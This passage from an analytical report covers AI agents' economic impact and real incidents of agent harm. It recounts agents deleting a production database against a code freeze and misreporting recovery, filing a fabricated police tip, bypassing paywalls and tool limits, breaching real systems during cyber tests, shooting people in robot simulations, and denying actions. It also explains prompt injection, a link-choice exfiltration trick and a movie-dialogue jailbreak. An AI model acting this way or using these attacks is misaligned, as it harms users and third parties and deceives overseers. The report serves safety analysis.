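The judge ranked the models well, so it could help a developer decide which of two agents is better, but a client who relied on it would pay for a lot of bad work. Checking a design properly requires operating professional software, which was one of the agents' own weaknesses.

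People can also misjudge how much time they save. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were much weaker than today's agents, so the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. The programmers' misjudgment is a better reason for caution, because many claims about time saved rely on what users say.

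### Weak agents or slow employers?

AI has done less for the economy than its benchmark scores might suggest. This may be because agents can't do the work alone, or because organizations are slow to use agents that can.

The first explanation fits the evidence on whole jobs better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the strongest models, employees who know how to use them and good reason to automate. Their agents still need a lot of help, and reluctant managers are unlikely to be the reason. The freelance results also support the first explanation. Those projects came with clear briefs and complete files, and the agents didn't have to adapt to an employer's habits, but people judged most of the work to be worse than a professional's.

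Individuals have adopted AI quickly. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, adds that the share of people using it nearly every day has more than doubled. Employers may still be slow to adopt AI, because reorganizing a department around agents is much harder than asking a chatbot for advice.

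Slow adoption may matter more for small tasks that agents already do well. Epoch began to automate its basic charts once Fable 5.1 could make them reliably enough, but Epoch is a small organization that studies AI. A bank would first have to connect the agent to its systems and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Benchmark designers tend to leave out work that agents have mastered, so benchmark results are little help in estimating how much of that work people still do by hand.

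If ability is the main limit, the economic effect of agents could grow steadily as they reach the required standard on one task after another. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. Gradual improvement can still change one person's job abruptly. An agent that improves from meeting 65% of a rubric to meeting 90% leaves an employee with less to fix, while one that improves from 90% to 100% may leave the employee with nothing to do.

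## What goes wrong when agents act on real systems?

An employer can reject a bad chart, but an agent acting on a real system can do harm before anyone checks its work. Agents have deleted a live database and sent a false tip to the police. A backup limited the damage in the first case, and a spam filter limited it in the second. The newest models seem to cause less harm. On an OpenAI test of tasks chosen to provoke mistakes, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out three months later.

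### Why the kind of failure matters

A success rate counts every failure the same, but their consequences can be very different. Suppose an agent keeps a small company's books:

| Kind of failure | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task | The agent can't open an invoice and stops | Someone has to finish the job |
| Wrong result reported as right | It enters $1,200 as $12,000 and reports that the books are correct | Nobody looks for the mistake |
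| Irreversible act | It deletes the only copy of last year's records | The company may never get them back |
| Act beyond what the user authorized | It uses a manager's password to approve a payment | The company can't trust its controls, even if the payment was right |

If an agent leaves 20 of 100 jobs unfinished and a person needs 15 minutes to complete each one, its failures create five hours of work. A second agent that fails only once in 100 jobs would create eight times as much work if that failure deleted records that take 40 hours to re-enter.

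Most benchmarks wouldn't catch the misused password either, because they grade the final result and the payment went through correctly.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and had told it to show him every proposed change first. The agent deleted his live database anyway. Dhaka Stream reports that the database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

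Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent, when he questioned it, called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025). These phrases made headlines, but they are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation of its behavior whether or not the explanation is true.

Lemkin said the agent also made up reports and user data, and told him the database couldn't be recovered. He seems to have believed this, but The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the company had backups and that users could restore a project with one click. The false claim about recovery could have done Lemkin more harm than the deletion if he had started to rebuild the database by hand.

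Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". It was possible because the freeze was only an instruction to the agent. The agent still had access to delete live data, and nothing else in the system stopped it.

### A false tip to the police

A year later, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was from the Philadelphia police department's site on unsolved murders. Late on the evening of July 18, 2026, the model filled in the site's tip form with a made-up tip. It wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

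Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open accounts, log in to sites, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Nobody wrote a rule against sending the police an invented witness statement, presumably because most people would know not to. Developers can't anticipate every page on the web, so an agent that treats everything they haven't forbidden as allowed will eventually do something they would have forbidden.

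The police system marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic found the incident on September 28, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

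In these other cases, Claude found a way around an obstacle. That persistence also helps agents complete ordinary tasks. In the *Odysseys* tests, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes found an archived copy of a page when a website blocked it. An agent can't always tell whether a site's owner would object to a workaround, but a request for payment is a fairly clear sign that they would.

Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't easily check this judgment because the report leaves out some details and the organizations' names, partly at their request. After the report, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This prevents a repeat of the false tip during testing, but Anthropic now has to test web agents on copies of sites, which lack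 some of the pop-ups, blocks and sudden changes found on the live web.

### Security tests that reached real systems

More serious incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

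That is about one run in five, but ordinary users are unlikely to see anything like this rate, because they don't usually ask an agent with its safeguards off to break into a network. AISI itself noticed the behavior and published a report on August 4. It no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests.

In four other incidents, the testers didn't intend Claude to have internet access. An outside company had built the evaluations, and Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection. But a configuration mistake left Claude connected to the internet, and it gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A human tester could also mistake the real systems for simulated ones at first, but would probably stop on realizing that they belonged to someone else.

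Such incidents are hard to find afterward. To look for others, Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that matched, which were too many for people to read. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, although Claude could have missed some cases.

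OpenAI had a similar problem that summer, when its agents allegedly entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

### How often do agents cause harm in tests?

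OpenAI's computer-use safety test covers more ordinary work. These are the shares of harmful outcomes that OpenAI reported in September 2026:

| Model | Model alone | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

Auto-review is a separate safeguard that can refuse an agent's action. For the first column, OpenAI ran every model in the same plain harness, without the reviews and confirmation requests its products normally use, so users of those products should see fewer problems than the column shows.

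OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to provoke mistakes, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use. The choice of tasks could also affect the comparison between models. For example, if OpenAI looked for tasks on which its earlier models had misbehaved, Sol would look worse than it would on a fresh set. OpenAI also designed and ran the test, and its own new model came first. Even so, a ninefold drop is large, and Anthropic's models also improved on the test, with Fable 5.1 causing about half as many harmful outcomes as Fable 5.

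Auto-review removed about four-fifths of Sol's harmful outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra's few remaining mistakes may be harder for a reviewer to recognize, or there may be too few of them to measure the effect well.

Even very rare failures matter when many people use agents. If ten million people each gave an agent one task a day, and one task in a million ended in serious harm, there would be about ten such cases every day.

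### Instructions planted by an attacker

These incidents all happened without anyone tricking the agents. In a prompt injection attack, by contrast, someone plants text in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will treat it as an instruction.

The attack can work because the user's request and the material the model reads both reach it as text in the same prompt. Suppose an agent is sorting invoices, and one of them contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address. A person wouldn't notice the instruction, but an agent that works from the document's text would read it and might forward the invoices.

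The risk of data theft is greatest when an agent can access private data, reads material from strangers and can send information out. Willison (2026) calls attacks that exploit this combination "lethal trifecta" attacks. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but a useful assistant often needs them all. An agent that answers email, for example, has to read private messages, including some from strangers, and send replies.

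An agent can leak data just by opening a web page. An attacker could tell it to add the user's recent answers to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and visit that address, which the server would then record. Anthropic therefore limited Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. Software enforces this limit, so an attacker can't bypass it by persuading the model to ignore it.

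Ayush Paul found a gap in this protection. The tool could also open links that appeared on web pages. In principle, a hostile page could list a different link for every city and tell Claude to open the one for the user's home town. Claude's choice of link would reveal where the user lives, without Claude having to write a new address.

A low success rate is less reassuring for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also study which wording works and reuse it.

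### Safe answers, unsafe robots

A model that gives safe answers in writing may still act dangerously when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) reports on five current Claude models in six everyday situations. The models first answered written questions about the situations, nearly always helpfully, honestly and safely. They did much worse when they then controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

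Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied doing so in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

These failures probably need different remedies. The models often misunderstood what was around them, and a model that doesn't recognize a toddler can't follow a rule about toddlers and knives. Better vision could help with that, but not with Fable 5.1's denials, because the model already had some idea of the truth and still gave a false report. Those denials are much closer to what the Replit agent did.

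Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who did the work in an Anthropic research program, caution that they designed the scenarios to bring out failures and that the rates don't reflect the real world. The three-in-ten rate for handing over a knife, for example, doesn't predict how often a household robot would do it. The comparison between written answers and behavior is more informative because both were tested in the same situations. It suggests that a developer who tests only a model's answers could badly overestimate how safe the model is when it controls a robot.

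Other tests also found unsafe behavior, but it varied widely between models. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put models in control of a simulated robot whose tools included a gun. The models' only task was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. In a scene where a man was beating a worker, Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Nobody had authorized the robot to use force, though some people might defend the second shooting.

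Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. This is encouraging, but 30 runs of a scene are too few to rule out a shooting rate of several percent.

Models can also fail to refuse when a person asks for something dangerous. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlled real pairs of robot arms. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials across five hazardous tasks, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that task every time, and the models refused in only 2 of the other 280 trials. The arms may have failed at many of the tasks, so the number of refusals doesn't show how often they would have hurt someone.

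A model that normally refuses a harmful request may comply if the request is reworded. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* mentions a case in which researchers got a chatbot to deliver an explosive device with a robot by presenting the instructions as movie dialogue. Popular AI argues that refusals are a weak safety boundary and that the machine itself needs limits. For example, a cap on a robot arm's speed and force applies however the request is worded.

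### What protection costs

There are five common ways to limit the harm an agent can do. All of them slow the work down, and none covers everything:

| Protection | Cost in speed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent stops when it needs access it doesn't have | Misuse of the access it does have |
| Backups | Saving and restoring data takes time | Payments, messages and anything else outside the backup |
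| Test copies | Someone has to build the copy and transfer the finished work | Problems that appear only on the live system |
| Human approval | The agent waits for an answer | Requests that look harmless or that nobody reads |
| Automatic review | Each check adds a delay, and false alarms interrupt the work | Harm that the reviewer doesn't recognize |

Either limited permissions or a test copy would have protected Lemkin's database. An agent that could change only a test copy could have ignored the freeze without touching live data. But someone would then have had to move the finished changes to the live system, which is slower and can introduce mistakes. Backups take less time until something goes wrong, and they worked every time in Kaya and colleagues' scripted database tests, but a backup could not have withdrawn the tip to the Philadelphia police.

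Human approval can take up much of the time that an agent is supposed to save. If an agent takes 300 actions and a person spends 15 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take 75 minutes, while the median job in OSWorld 2.0 takes a person about 96 minutes to complete. After dozens of harmless requests, people are tempted to approve the next one without reading it, or to switch the requests off.

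Careful readers can be misled too, because they often depend on the agent's own description of its proposed action. "Submit the contact form" sounds harmless unless the reader knows what the form says and who will receive it. Lemkin had no particular reason to doubt the agent when it told him the data was gone.

One compromise is for the agent to ask the user only about actions that are serious or hard to undo. According to OpenAI, Astra can ask the user a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes reasonable assumptions about minor decisions but waits on consequential ones. This saves a lot of time as long as the model can tell which decisions are consequential, which Haiku 4.5 failed to do when it treated a police form as just another example task.

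Automatic review leaves routine decisions to software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into categories, that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, whereas the false tip went unnoticed for ten weeks.

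The main drawback of automatic review is false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a job with 300 harmless actions has a 95% chance of at least one needless interruption. Cutting that rate to 0.1% lowers the chance to 26%, but a more lenient reviewer will probably also let more harmful actions through. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to approve a paused action and continue, but when the same check stops an agent that a company runs through OpenAI's API, the whole task ends.

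A reviewer is also less useful if the agent looks for ways around it. OpenAI tested Astra for this with tasks it could complete only by evading an Auto-review refusal, and made sure that evasion was possible. Astra never tried it. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. OpenAI monitors agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so it may have less warning before Astra does something wrong.
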